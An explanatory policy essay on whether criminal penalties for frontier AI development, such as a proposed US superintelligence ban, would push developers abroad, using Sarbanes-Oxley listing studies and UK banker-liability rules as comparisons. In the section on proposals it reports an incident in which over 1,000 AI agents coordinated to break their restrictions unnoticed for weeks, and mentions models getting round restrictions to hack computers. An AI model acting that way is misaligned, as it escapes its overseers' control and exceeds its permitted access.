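# Would national criminal liability for AI drive developers abroad?

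## The claim that criminal liability would drive AI developers abroad

Jurisdictional flight is the movement of people, assets or operations to another country to escape a law. People who raise it in arguments about artificial intelligence usually predict that if one country makes it a crime to build certain AI systems, the companies that can build them will do so elsewhere. Few companies can build such systems. A frontier developer, one of the handful that train the most capable models, needs specialised researchers, a great deal of money, and compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models).

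"Regulatory arbitrage" means arranging an activity so that a more lenient set of rules applies to it. People often use the term for developers moving abroad, but arbitrage may involve no physical move. A company that keeps its offices in San Francisco and trains its models through a subsidiary in the Gulf has engaged in arbitrage, even if hardly any of its staff have relocated.

In its strongest form, the argument is that AI developers can move abroad and that criminal liability gives their executives a personal reason to do so. A trained model is a file that is easy to move across borders. The researchers who could make the next one are few and well paid, and many governments would welcome them. A company can pass the cost of a fine on to its shareholders, but nobody can serve a prison sentence for an executive, and executives decide where the company goes. If developers leave, the home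 country may be worse off than if it had passed no law, because the dangerous work would continue under a government that scrutinizes it less, and the home regulator could no longer inspect it.

That argument depends on people or companies moving abroad and on the move putting them beyond the reach of the law. Evidence that they moved is not enough to support it, because they can sometimes still be prosecuted. States claim the power to punish some conduct outside their territory (extraterritorial jurisdiction) and ask one another to surrender suspects for trial (extradition).

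### Who makes the claim

AI companies have made a similar claim about state regulation. In August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to California state senator Scott Wiener to oppose SB 1047, Wiener's bill on safety duties for frontier developers. Kwon warned that it would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The governor vetoed the bill, so the prediction was never tested. Such warnings are weak evidence by themselves, because a company that dislikes a bill has an incentive to predict that developers will leave, whether or not it has considered moving.

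The claim carries more weight when it comes from people who want strict law. ControlAI is a campaign group that seeks a worldwide ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI able to outdo humanity as a whole. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, its representatives Leahy and Alfour argue against halting data centre construction in the United States. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in the Senate in March, would halt it until Congress passes an AI safety law. They say companies that could not build new data centres would put the money into better algorithms, which have already cut the cost of training a model equivalent to GPT-2, an early OpenAI system, from around $43,000 to about $73. Companies would also get more out of their existing data centres, or they would "simply move ASI development abroad", for example to the United Arab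 Emirates or China.

As evidence for that last step, Leahy and Alfour cite a *New Yorker* report that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, once proposed that the company make money by getting world powers, including China and Russia, to bid against each other. They also list departures: Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started a company in Israel that also has an office in California, Yann LeCun of Meta is starting one in France, and researchers from several American laboratories have returned to China. These examples show that people in the field are mobile and that at least one executive could imagine foreign governments as patrons. However, none of these people was escaping a criminal law, and Brockman's idea, which dates from OpenAI's early days, was about making money.

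Leahy and Alfour also argue that even if no American company built superintelligence anywhere in the world, a foreign one might, and they name Alibaba as a company that openly pursues it. This would be displacement, in which a restricted activity grows at foreign rivals although no domestic company has moved. Displacement is easy to confuse with flight, but it could seriously undermine a law even if no developer left the country, and stopping developers from leaving would not prevent it.

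ControlAI's Leahy and Alfour still think it good for a country to ban superintelligence on its own. There is some tension here, since a company could move to the Emirates to escape a ban on superintelligence as easily as to escape a ban on data centres. They treat the two bans differently because of what the country gives up. Data centres and present-day models have military, scientific and economic uses, which a country loses if it renounces them alone. They regard a superintelligence that no one can control as a threat to the government of the country that builds it, so a country loses nothing worth having by renouncing it. This justifies the ban at home but does not stop a company from leaving and building superintelligence elsewhere, which by ControlAI's own account endangers everyone. ControlAI's main proposal is therefore an international agreement whose obligations begin only once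 enough countries have joined.

They therefore see the risk that developers will move abroad as a reason to choose carefully what to prohibit and to recruit other countries, but not as a reason to forgo penalties. The sponsors of the data-centre moratorium also anticipated this risk. Their bill would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable safeguards, so a developer that moved to a permissive country might struggle to equip a data centre there.

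### The proposals that raise the question

The most far-reaching criminal proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. An announcement from Sanders' office three weeks earlier, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cited a July incident in which more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents coordinated to break the restrictions on them. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

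The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause "advanced" AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill's text defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors define "advanced" AI as systems whose training took 10^25 or more computing operations. The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, companies could develop or sell such systems only under a charter from the department.

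A third category matters more for existing companies than either of these. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, pointed to the bill's six "superintelligence precursor" characteristics, traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of them, and this includes deployment inside the company. The first trait is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Another is getting round restrictions in order to hack into computers. The bill's sponsors have said that today's models can do both, and Schlangen concludes that the bill would outlaw what frontier developers are building now. Schlangen opposes the bill, but the inference relies on the sponsors' own words and looks sound. If it is right, the main American developers would face a choice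 on the day the bill took effect.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the planned bill, sets a maximum of 20 years in prison for individuals and likens this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* explains as forced shutdown and legal dissolution. The penalties apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the prohibitions, and a prosecutor might well describe moving abroad to continue forbidden work as an attempt to circumvent them. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness generally means consciously disregarding a serious and unjustifiable risk, so an executive who continued after being warned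 that a model might have a listed trait could be liable even without intending to build a model with that trait.

ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since spoken of a "skinny bill" for the new Congress that would target only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and he thinks it could win some Republican votes. A safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind endorsed the larger bill by name. People like them are unlikely to emigrate to continue work they have asked Congress to ban, so a company that tried to move abroad would probably lose some of its staff.

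ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, written with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, would prohibit the development of superintelligence in the United Kingdom, monitor and restrict its precursors, and commit the country to leading negotiations on an international agreement. ControlAI has said that sympathetic lawmakers will introduce the bill soon, but its short announcement does not mention penalties. Restricting precursors is somewhat at odds with the group's warning to the United States against giving them up unilaterally, though a restriction can be much milder than a ban. Google DeepMind, the leading developer in London, has an American parent, so work could leave Britain by moving between the company's offices, which is much easier than relocating a whole multinational.

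Criminal law on AI can be much narrower than this. Tennessee's legislature passed a bill on 30 April 2026. As introduced, the bill made it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to encourage suicide or criminal homicide. BillTrack50's *TN SB1493* (2025) also lists training a system to develop an emotional relationship with a person or to simulate a human being. That version required proof of knowledge, which is harder to establish than recklessness. A developer worried about the rule on suicide and homicide can simply train its models differently.

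### Six things that can move

"The company will leave" can refer to at least six different events, and they have very different effects on who can go to prison.

The cheapest way for a company to relocate is to change where its shares trade. A company with a cross-listing, whose shares trade both at home and on a foreign exchange, can drop one of the two. This can matter a great deal for offences that concern investors, such as certifying false accounts, but it hardly matters for a ban on building an AI system, because that offence has nothing to do with the shares.

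Legal domicile, the country under whose law the company exists, is nearly as easy to change on paper. Changing it, which lawyers call redomiciling, would affect one of the penalties in the Sanders-Casar bill, because a government can dissolve a company that exists under its own law but generally not one that exists under Irish or Emirati law. The US government could still close the foreign company's American subsidiaries and go after their assets. An executive who still worked in California would face the same risk of prison, because the bill applies to any "person or entity".

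A headquarters is where a company's senior people work, or at least where the company says they work. If only the official address moves, the effect is much the same as changing domicile. If the senior people move too, the company has relocated staff, which has a different effect.

A court cannot imprison a researcher or executive who lives abroad unless they return or are extradited. Extradition usually depends on dual criminality, the rule that the conduct must be a crime in both countries, and a ban that only one country has enacted may fail that test. But moving abroad protects only the people who go, and only while they stay away from their old country and any other that would extradite them. Colleagues who remain and help with the banned project are as exposed to prosecution as before.

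Moving compute abroad changes where training physically happens, and politicians and campaigners tend to have this in mind when they talk about data centres in the Gulf. It may be enough to avoid a law that regulates data centres, but probably not one that regulates development. An engineer in San Francisco who directs a training run in Abu Dhabi is still, on any ordinary reading, developing a model in San Francisco. The Sanders-Casar bill also covers possession and funding, so an American investor who pays for the run could be liable even if all the engineers had left the country.

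Finally, a developer that moved everything else abroad but kept selling to Americans would still be deploying its system in the United States, which the bill also forbids. To avoid liability, the company would have to give up its American customers and so lose the business that the move was meant to save.

Under a ban on AI development, changing a company's listing or domicile would leave individuals about as exposed to criminal liability as before. They could change their exposure by moving abroad themselves, but they could keep working at the frontier only if the compute and the money were abroad too. Companies most readily make cheap moves, such as changing their listing or domicile, but these offer executives the least protection.

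### When leaving pays

A simple condition describes when the threat of punishment gives someone a reason to go. Write p(home) for the chance of punishment if they stay and p(away) for the chance after moving. C is what the punishment would cost them and M is the cost of the move. Leaving pays if

(p(home) − p(away)) × C > M.

The gain from escaping liability by moving abroad depends on how much the move lowers the chance of punishment, and therefore on how much of the company prosecutors can still reach. Suppose, for illustration, that punishment would cost a company $1 billion and that its chance at home is 2%. If moving lowers the chance to 1.5%, because prosecutors can still reach most of the company's people and assets, the expected saving is $5 million. If moving lowers it to zero, the expected saving is $20 million. Neither sum would pay for moving a large company. If moving cost $10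 billion, also an illustrative figure, the punishment would have to cost $500 billion to justify a move that removed the risk entirely, and $2 trillion to justify one that lowered it to 1.5%.

The difference may also be negative, with p(away) higher than p(home), if the people in charge still have to visit the United States or keep family and property there. A developer that leaves in a hurry draws attention, and its departure may help prove that it knew it was breaking the law.

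The condition compares breaking the law at home with breaking it abroad, but it omits a third option that most companies have, which is to stay and obey. The appeal of that option depends on what the law forbids. If compliance means not training models to encourage suicide, it costs almost nothing, and no sensible company would move abroad to avoid it. If compliance means giving up frontier development, the company may lose most of its future business. If the forbidden work is worth $50 billion to a company and moving costs $10 billion, leaving yields about $40 billion more than obeying. The 1.5% chance of a $1 billion punishment that remains after the move reduces that gain by only $15 million. The company would be leaving because of the ban itself, and it would have nearly as much reason to leave if the ban carried no prison term.

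This seems to be the best case for the flight claim, but it concerns sweeping prohibitions more than criminal liability. A government could also weaken the incentive to leave. The forbidden work is worth $50 billion only to a company that can still do it and sell the results. If the loss of American customers, together with export controls (rules that require government permission to send listed goods, software or technology abroad), cut its value to $8 billion, the company would do better to stay and obey. Sanders and Casar want American policy to use such controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. The case for flight also depends heavily on a factual question: how much of its compute a developer could take abroad.

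The calculation is different for executives. A convicted company might lose money or cease to exist, but a convicted executive could spend up to 20 years in prison, and no insurer or shareholder can take on part of that sentence. Moving is also easier for an executive, who has to relocate a household, than for a company, which has to relocate data centres, contracts and hundreds or thousands of employees. An executive who would pay $200 million to avoid a conviction and could move for $1 million should go if moving cuts the risk of conviction from 2% to zero, because that reduction is worth $4 million. The same reduction was worth only $20 million to a company that would have to spend $10 billion to move. If moving cut the risk only to 1.5%, the executive would break even. Someone who fears prison more than this expected-value calculation assumes would move for a smaller reduction in risk.

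The executive also has easier options than emigrating, such as resigning, moving to a job without responsibility for the risky decisions, or refusing to approve the project. The company can replace an executive who leaves. A conflict of interest arises when the person at risk controls whether the company relocates, because a chief executive might move the whole company for their own safety at the shareholders' expense. A board that noticed would have good reason to refuse and to look for a chief executive willing to stay and comply.

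## Foreign companies and US stock listings after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, gave chief executives a personal reason to care where their companies' shares traded. Section 906 requires the chief executive and finance chief of any company that reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to certify in writing that each financial report fairly presents the company's condition. According to the Federalist Society's *Memorandum Concerning Criminal Penalties of Section 906 of the Sarbanes Oxley Statute*, an officer who certifies a report while knowing that it falls short faces up to ten years in prison, and one who does so "willfully" faces up to twenty, which is also the maximum in the Sanders-Casar bill on superintelligence. The U.S. Code's *Failure of corporate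 officers to certify financial reports* (2021) adds a fine of up to $5 million. Biden (2003), in *Interpretation of Title IX of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, H.R. 3763*, put on the Senate record a Justice Department letter confirming that prosecutors could also use existing criminal law against executives who fail to certify.

Section 404 burdens companies with compliance costs more than it exposes anyone to prison. It requires management to maintain internal controls (the checks meant to keep false figures out of the accounts) and report every year on whether they work. An outside auditor must then attest to management's assessment. Companies complained about this section more than any other.

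The Act also applied to the hundreds of foreign companies that had cross-listed in New York. Congress gave them no general exemption, although some people had pressed for one while the bill was under discussion. Piotroski and Srinivasan (2008), in *Regulation and Bonding*, explain that the Act covers every company with SEC reporting duties. It leaves out only foreign companies whose shares trade informally over the counter in the United States, or that sell shares privately to large institutions under SEC Rule 144A.

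The Act's criminal provision, section 906, took effect long before the expensive one, section 404, which requires companies to file a report on their controls. The law firm Faegre Baker Daniels (2002) noted in August that section 906 already bound all companies filing with the SEC, American or foreign. Large American companies had to comply with section 404 from November 2004, but the SEC repeatedly extended the deadline for foreign ones. The larger foreign companies had until their first financial year ending after 15 July 2006, and the smaller ones had a year more. So for about four years, the head of a foreign company listed in New York could go to prison for a false certificate, although the company did not yet have to comply with section 404.

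### The case that New York was losing companies

In November 2006 a group of 22 business leaders and academics warned in the *Interim Report of the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation* (Zingales, Glauber and colleagues, 2006) that the United States was losing its lead in share listings. Their evidence came mostly from initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public on an exchange. They looked at "global" IPOs, those held outside a company's home country, because these companies can choose freely among exchanges. The US share of the money raised in global IPOs fell from 50% in 2000 to 5% in 2005, and its share of the number of offerings fell from 37% to 10%. The committee later reported in *The Competitiveness Position of the U.S. Public Equity Market* that the US share of the number of global IPOs was 44.5% in 1996, 8.9% in 2006 and 10.1% in the first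 nine months of 2007.

Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, and Senator Charles Schumer commissioned a McKinsey study, which appeared in 2007. The New York Fed observed that it echoed many of the Committee's concerns. The heads of the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq both said publicly that the Act was putting foreign companies off. The London Stock Exchange surveyed 80 companies that had listed in London, and 90% of those that had considered a US listing said the Act had made London more attractive. All three exchanges stood to gain from this claim, much as AI companies do when they predict that a bill will drive engineers away.

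Despite its warning, the Committee asked for no change to the text of the Act, including section 404, which it wanted regulators to apply more cheaply. Although several of its members were chief executives of large companies, it supported criminal enforcement against individuals, including chief executives, "with whom the buck should stop". It worried only about the prosecution of whole companies, and wanted prosecutors to reserve that for firms that had become criminal from top to bottom. The best-known statement of the flight argument therefore endorsed personal criminal liability and attributed the problem to compliance costs and lawsuits.

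Luigi Zingales, a University of Chicago economist and the main author of the Committee's section on competitiveness, tried to find out what had caused the decline. In *Is the U.S. Capital Market Losing its Competitive Edge?* (2007), he first ruled out two innocent explanations. The end of the technology boom did not account for the fall, because New York also lost share among companies outside technology. The rise of China, India and Russia, whose companies had their own reasons to prefer London or Hong Kong, did not account for it either, because the US share still fell from 50% to 10% when companies from those countries were excluded.

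The cost of complying with the Act did not explain the fall either. For a company worth $750 million, Zingales put the annual cost at $2.1 million, about half of it in lost productivity. Earlier research had found that a US listing lowered a company's cost of capital by about 0.9 percentage points, which would save this company $6.75 million a year. If the $2.1 million is a fixed cost, the savings from a listing exceed it for any company worth more than about $230 million. The average company that held a global IPO elsewhere was worth $387 million, so listing in New York would have saved it about $1.4 million a year after compliance costs.

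Zingales suspected that personal liability accounted for part of the gap. Settlements of shareholder class actions in the United States had grown from $150 million in 1997 to $9.7 billion in 2005, and in a few famous cases, including Enron, directors had paid some of the money themselves. A director gets a tiny part of shareholders' gains from a New York listing but must pay all of a personal judgment, and so might turn down a listing that would be good for the company. An AI company's chief executive would have the same conflict of interest over relocation. As evidence, Zingales noted that 94% of the money raised in global IPOs outside the United States was raised by companies that also sold shares to American institutions under Rule 144A, which shields them from much of this liability.

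That evidence is suggestive but hard to interpret. Rule 144A also frees a company from section 404 and from American disclosure rules, so its popularity does not show which burden the companies wanted to avoid. The liability was also mostly civil. Ernst & Young surveyed executives at 20 of the 42 American companies that had listed on AIM, London's market for smaller companies. Asked their main reason for listing there, 30% cited access to institutional investors and 20% cited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Two-fifths of the companies already complied with the Act or were preparing to.

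Others doubted there was a crisis. Langton (2006), in *Committee on Capital Markets Regulation interim report draws mixed reviews*, reported critics' objections that emerging-market governments were privatising large state companies, that American investment banks charged higher fees than European ones, and that foreign markets had matured. The Congressional Research Service's *Sarbanes-Oxley and the Competitive Position of U.S. Stock Markets* concluded that competition among exchanges depended more on basic market conditions than on differences in regulatory cost.

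### Which companies chose London instead

A falling market share cannot settle this dispute, because the companies seeking foreign listings in 2005 were different from those of 1999. Piotroski and Srinivasan therefore modelled each company's choice of exchange. They collected 1,503 foreign listings on American and British exchanges between June 1995 and June 2006, by companies from 82 countries. For the 1,021 with usable data and a real choice between the two, they estimated the probability of picking a US exchange from the company's size, profitability, industry, home country and auditor, and from conditions on each exchange. They then tested whether that probability fell after July 2002.

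They also had to separate the Act's effect from that of AIM's growing popularity. They controlled for the number of domestic companies joining each exchange. British companies that join AIM are not usually avoiding American law, so a rise in their listings reflects AIM's appeal for other reasons. They also controlled for the number of foreign companies entering the United States by routes the Act does not cover, which should fall if the country had become less attractive for reasons unrelated to the Act.

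With these controls, the average company was about 16% less likely to choose the United States after the Act. Small companies accounted for the drop. Piotroski and Srinivasan found no significant change among companies large enough for the New York Stock Exchange. The probability of a US listing rose by about 1% among those choosing between Nasdaq and London's Main Market, and fell by about 28% among smaller companies choosing between Nasdaq and AIM.

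To see how much business New York had lost, the researchers used the pattern from before the Act to predict where each later company would list. Nearly half of the decline in the US share came from changes in the kinds of company that were listing. The rest came from about ninety companies that listed in London when the model predicted New York, four-fifths of them on AIM. Together they were worth about $36.5 billion. They tended to be less profitable than the companies that did list in the United States, and fewer of them used a leading auditor. A smaller group, worth $24.6 billion, listed in New York when the model predicted London. Nearly all of these were large, profitable companies from emerging markets.

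The strictness itself probably attracted this group. Finance scholars use the term "bonding" for when a company from a country with weak investor protection submits to American law so that outside shareholders will trust it and pay more for its shares. A tougher law makes the company's commitment to those shareholders more credible. An established company from a well-governed country gains less from bonding, and a small company may gain too little to cover the largely fixed cost of compliance.

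The study includes only companies that listed in one of the two countries, so it misses any that stayed at home or listed in Hong Kong because of the Act. Piotroski and Srinivasan warn that other events of the same period, including the accounting scandals, make it difficult to prove that the Act caused the change.

Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2007) argue in *Has New York Become Less Competitive in Global Markets?* that the typical foreign company on AIM would never have listed in New York. The median company had total assets of $11.5 million, and no company that joined the New York Stock Exchange in their sample was that small. However, their database covered few small companies. Piotroski and Srinivasan gathered the accounts by hand and found that 159 of the 303 foreign companies on AIM met Nasdaq's requirements. Their evidence is better on this point and suggests that the Act diverted some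 small companies, though far fewer than AIM's growth would imply.

### Whether a New York listing lost its value

If the Act had made a New York listing a burden, investors should have paid less for companies that had one. Doidge and colleagues measured this with Tobin's q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. Foreign companies listed on US exchanges have a higher q than similar companies without a US listing, a difference called the "cross-listing premium". The premium averaged 17.5% from 1990 to 2001 and 14.3% from 2002 to 2005, a fall that could be due to chance. Excluding 1999, when technology shares were extraordinarily expensive, the earlier average is 15.4%. London listings carried no premium in any year, so a company that moved its listing from New York to London would have lost the premium.

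Zingales used the same research team's figures to compare 1997–2001 with 2003–2005 and found that the premium had almost halved. The difference probably comes largely from the choice of years, since the stock-market bubble takes up much of the shorter base period. Even with those years, the fall was only weakly significant.

The strongest evidence of harm comes from the legal scholar Kate Litvak. Piotroski and Srinivasan report that, in one of her studies, the share prices of foreign companies listed in the United States fell on news that the Act would apply to them. *Sarbanes-Oxley and the Cross-Listing Premium* (Litvak 2007) compared these companies with two other groups over the year in which Congress passed the Act: similar companies from the same countries with no US listing, and companies whose shares traded in the United States by the exempt routes. The valuations of companies subject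 to the Act fell significantly relative to both groups. The premium for trading in the United States held roughly steady, while the premium for being under US regulation shrank. Smaller and riskier companies lost the most, along with those from well-governed countries. *The Long-Term Effect of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on Cross-Listing Premia* (Litvak 2008) found that the premium was still below its earlier level at the end of 2005.

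Litvak's comparison with exempt companies strengthens the study, because a general loss of faith in American markets should have hurt those companies too. But Doidge and colleagues later found that the Act had at most a weak effect on foreign companies' share prices, and the question is unresolved. This disagreement matters less for criminal liability, because share prices reflect costs to shareholders. An executive's fear of prison would show up more clearly in decisions about where to list and whether to leave.

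### Who left once leaving became easy

Until 2007 a foreign company could take its shares off the New York Stock Exchange and still be subject to the Act. To end its duties to the SEC, which lawyers call deregistering, it generally had to show it had fewer than 300 shareholders resident in the United States, and few large companies could. Even under this rule, Piotroski and Srinivasan cite a count of 96 foreign companies that deregistered from 2002 to 2005, up from 22 in the previous twelve years. Critics of the Act could still argue that the foreign companies that stayed did so only because they could not leave.

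In March 2007 the SEC adopted Rule 12h-6, which lets a foreign company deregister if less than 5% of worldwide trading in its shares takes place in the United States. A company above that limit could leave the exchange, wait twelve months while its American trading declined, and then deregister. The rule created a nearly ideal test of whether the Act drove foreign companies away, because any that wanted to escape it could now do so within about a year.

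Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2010), in *Why Do Foreign Firms Leave U.S. Equity Markets?*, identified 141 foreign companies that voluntarily left a major US exchange and deregistered between 2002 and 2008. Of these, 75 used the new deregistration rule. In June 2007, the first month it was in force, 28 companies left. Departures then slowed: 18 companies left in 2008, and 13 more had used the rule by mid-December 2009. US exchanges had 866 foreign listings in 2005, so fewer than one company in ten used the rule in its first two years.

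British Airways, Air France and Bayer were among the companies that left. Those that left had slower sales growth than those that stayed, and they were returning money to investors while the others were still raising it. A company that no longer needs outside capital gets little from a New York listing, regardless of the law. Doidge and colleagues found no sign that the companies whose shares fell most when Congress passed the Act were more likely to leave, as they should have been if the Act had driven the departures. Company size predicted departure before 2007 but not under the new rule.

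Some evidence points the other way. The companies that the Act had hurt most gained more from the announcement of Rule 12h-6, so investors did see some value in the exit. Doidge and colleagues also describe a study by Hostak and co-authors of 84 foreign companies that deregistered after the Act. It concluded that companies with weak governance left more to avoid closer monitoring than to save on compliance. This is the closest this literature comes to showing executives fleeing scrutiny. However, all 84 companies deregistered before the 2007 rule, when only companies with few American shareholders could leave.

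American companies could escape the Act's main requirements without involving another country, by selling themselves to private buyers and leaving the public market. *Going-Private Decisions and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, by Kamar, Karaca-Mandic and Talley, compared takeovers of American public companies with takeovers of foreign ones that the Act did not cover. In the year after the Act, small American companies became more likely to sell to private buyers. Large companies again showed little effect.

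### Companies moving from London to New York

Several of London's largest companies have recently moved towards the stricter law. The plumbing supplier Ferguson made New York its primary listing in 2022. The building-materials group CRH, which earned about three-quarters of its profit in North America, moved its primary listing there in 2023, and Flutter, the gambling company that owns FanDuel, followed in May 2024. In February 2026 AstraZeneca listed its ordinary shares on the New York Stock Exchange, while keeping its London listing and its headquarters in Cambridge.

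CRH and AstraZeneca already had American depositary receipts, which represent foreign shares, on US exchanges, so their executives were already signing certifications under section 906. Flutter's move is stronger evidence because the company had no US exchange listing before January 2024. When it listed, its chief executive and finance chief accepted a new risk of up to twenty years in prison. That risk is small for a company with sound accounts, and access to American investors evidently outweighed it.

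### How far the comparison with AI holds

All these studies measure the effect of the Act as a whole, so we can't tell from them how executives responded to the threat of prison alone. That threat may have mattered, because small companies were turning to AIM while the criminal provision applied to foreign companies and the costly section 404 did not. Piotroski and Srinivasan's data end in June 2006, just before the first foreign companies had to comply with section 404. But companies look years ahead when choosing where to list, and they knew section 404 was coming, so it could also explain the shift.

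A more informative finding is that small companies turned away from New York while large ones did not. Compliance costs are a much greater burden for a small company, but the heads of large and small companies face the same twenty-year sentence. If fear of prison had driven listing decisions, large companies should have turned away too. This suggests that cost was the main deterrent, although small companies with poor accounting also run a greater risk of certifying something false.

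The Act was also a mild test of criminal liability. Piotroski and Srinivasan note that prosecutors in the Enron, Tyco and WorldCom cases relied on laws that existed before 2002, so section 906 added less exposure than its maximum sentence suggests. They also cite research by Jordan Siegel showing that the SEC and minority investors had not effectively enforced American law against cross-listed foreign companies. Most importantly, an honest executive can obey section 906 and continue the same business, which a ban on frontier development would not allow. The listing studies are therefore a poor guide to prohibitions, but a fair guide to AI laws that punish false safety reports or concealed incidents.

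Foreign companies also gave up unusually little by leaving. A German manufacturer that dropped its New York listing kept its factories, staff and American customers, and lost only some access to capital. An American company already subject to the Act could not escape it by listing in London, because it would still have to report to the SEC. A young American company could avoid the Act by going public only in London. Eleven American companies chose London for their IPOs in the first nine months of 2006, raising $800 million, about 3% of what American companies raised in IPOs at home. Their executives were still subject to every other American criminal law, including the law on fraud.

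The AI developer most like the German manufacturer is a foreign one that sells its models in the United States. If Congress made it a crime to deploy certain systems, a company such as Alibaba could stop offering them to American customers and continue its work in China. An American developer that moved only its listing would be like the American company that lists in London.

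## Personal liability for senior bankers and the threat to leave London

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes a company's chief executive and finance chief answer for its accounts. Britain went further after the 2008 financial crisis, making each senior banker answer for a named part of the business and creating a prison sentence for some of those who cause a bank to fail. In 2013 a parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers escaped blame by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". The government responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which took effect for banks in March 2016, for insurers in December 2018, and for most other financial firms a year later.

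### How the regime works

Two regulators run the regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat customers and markets. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes how a bank appoints a chief executive, a finance chief or the chair of its risk committee. The bank must first judge the candidate "fit and proper" and then obtain approval from one or both regulators. It also files a statement of responsibilities, which lists the parts of the business that person will answer for. The regulators require the bank to assign certain responsibilities, such as outsourcing and the handling of whistleblowers, to one of its senior managers.

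If the bank later breaks a rule, the regulators can look up who was in charge. Under the "duty of responsibility", they can punish that manager for not taking the steps that someone in the post could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach. As first enacted, the law required managers to satisfy the regulator that they had taken such steps, a requirement that a UK government review of the legislation calls the "reverse burden". The Treasury announced in October 2015 that it would drop this requirement, so regulators have to prove that the manager failed to take those steps.

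Under this part of the law, regulators can fine a manager, censure them publicly or ban them from the industry, but these penalties are not criminal. Separate pay rules let a bank withhold deferred bonuses or claw back money already paid. Milder rules cover less senior staff. Employers must certify every year that those who could do significant harm are fit for their jobs, and must obtain references covering the past six years when they hire. The PRA found that firms were nervous about hiring anyone with an adverse comment on a reference. A banker with a poor record may therefore have reason to look for work abroad, where British rules do not oblige employers to ask for a reference.

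Regulators have punished few people. The FCA disclosed the outcomes of 47 investigations under the regime between 2016 and 2020, 18 of them into senior managers. One manager received a fine, one a ban, one gave a written undertaking about future conduct, and the other 15 faced no formal action. The fine went to Jes Staley, the American chief executive of Barclays, who had tried to identify a whistleblower. He kept his job for another three years. The law firm Ashurst noted that after more than eight years neither regulator had punished anyone for breaching the duty of responsibility itself. The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption found that 6% of investigations under the regime had led to enforcement.

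One of the few completed cases involved Iain Hunter, who had run Wyelands Bank and lived abroad. A&O Shearman's *Former chief executive of bank fined for failing to take reasonable steps* (2024) counted it as the third against a senior manager under the conduct rules. The Bank of England announced that Hunter would pay a fine of £118,808 and had promised not to work in a regulated role again. The PRA said it accepted that promise partly because he lived outside the United Kingdom. Living abroad did not protect Hunter from a fine, but he agreed to pay it, so the case does not show what regulators could have collected from someone who refused.

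### The crime of causing a bank to fail

Section 36 of the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013* created a separate criminal offence, which took effect on the same day as the regime, 7 March 2016. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison, an unlimited fine or both. A prosecutor must prove four things:

1. A senior manager took a decision about how the bank would carry on its business, agreed to it, or failed to take steps that could have prevented it.
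2. At the time, the manager knew of a risk that carrying out the decision might cause the bank, or another financial institution in its group, to fail.
3. The manager's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in that position.
4. Carrying out the decision did cause the failure.

Newspapers called this the crime of reckless banking, and the second and third elements resemble recklessness in American law. The fourth is much harder to satisfy. A manager who takes an outrageous gamble commits no offence under section 36 if the bank survives. If it collapses, the prosecutor still has to trace the collapse to one decision, even though banks usually fail after many decisions by many people, often during a general crisis. In *The Reckless Senior Banker*, Doyle, a barrister, doubted whether the offence would hold reckless bankers to account. On the day the offence took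 effect, Financial Reporter's *'Reckless' senior bankers face jail under new law* quoted a lawyer who thought a successful prosecution very unlikely.

A minister told the House of Lords in September 2024 that the justice ministry's court database had recorded no prosecution under section 36 since the offence was introduced (Parallel Parliament, *Financial Institutions*, 2024). Prosecutors had almost no bank failures to consider. The UK government's review, published in 2021, found that no bank or building society had entered insolvency since the end of 2014. In 2023 the Bank of England had to sell Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary, but that followed the collapse of its American parent.

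### HSBC's review of its headquarters

HSBC, then Europe's biggest bank, announced in April 2015 that it would consider moving its headquarters out of London. The Peninsula's *Global bank HSBC decides to stay in London* (2016) cited increased regulation and taxation as reasons for the review, and Burroughes (2016), in *HSBC Keeps Group HQ In UK, Decides Against Shift To Asia*, cited the government's bank levy and the possibility that Britain would leave the European Union. The levy was a tax on a bank's balance sheet, and banks headquartered in Britain paid it on their worldwide business, so HSBC paid British tax on its Asian operations.

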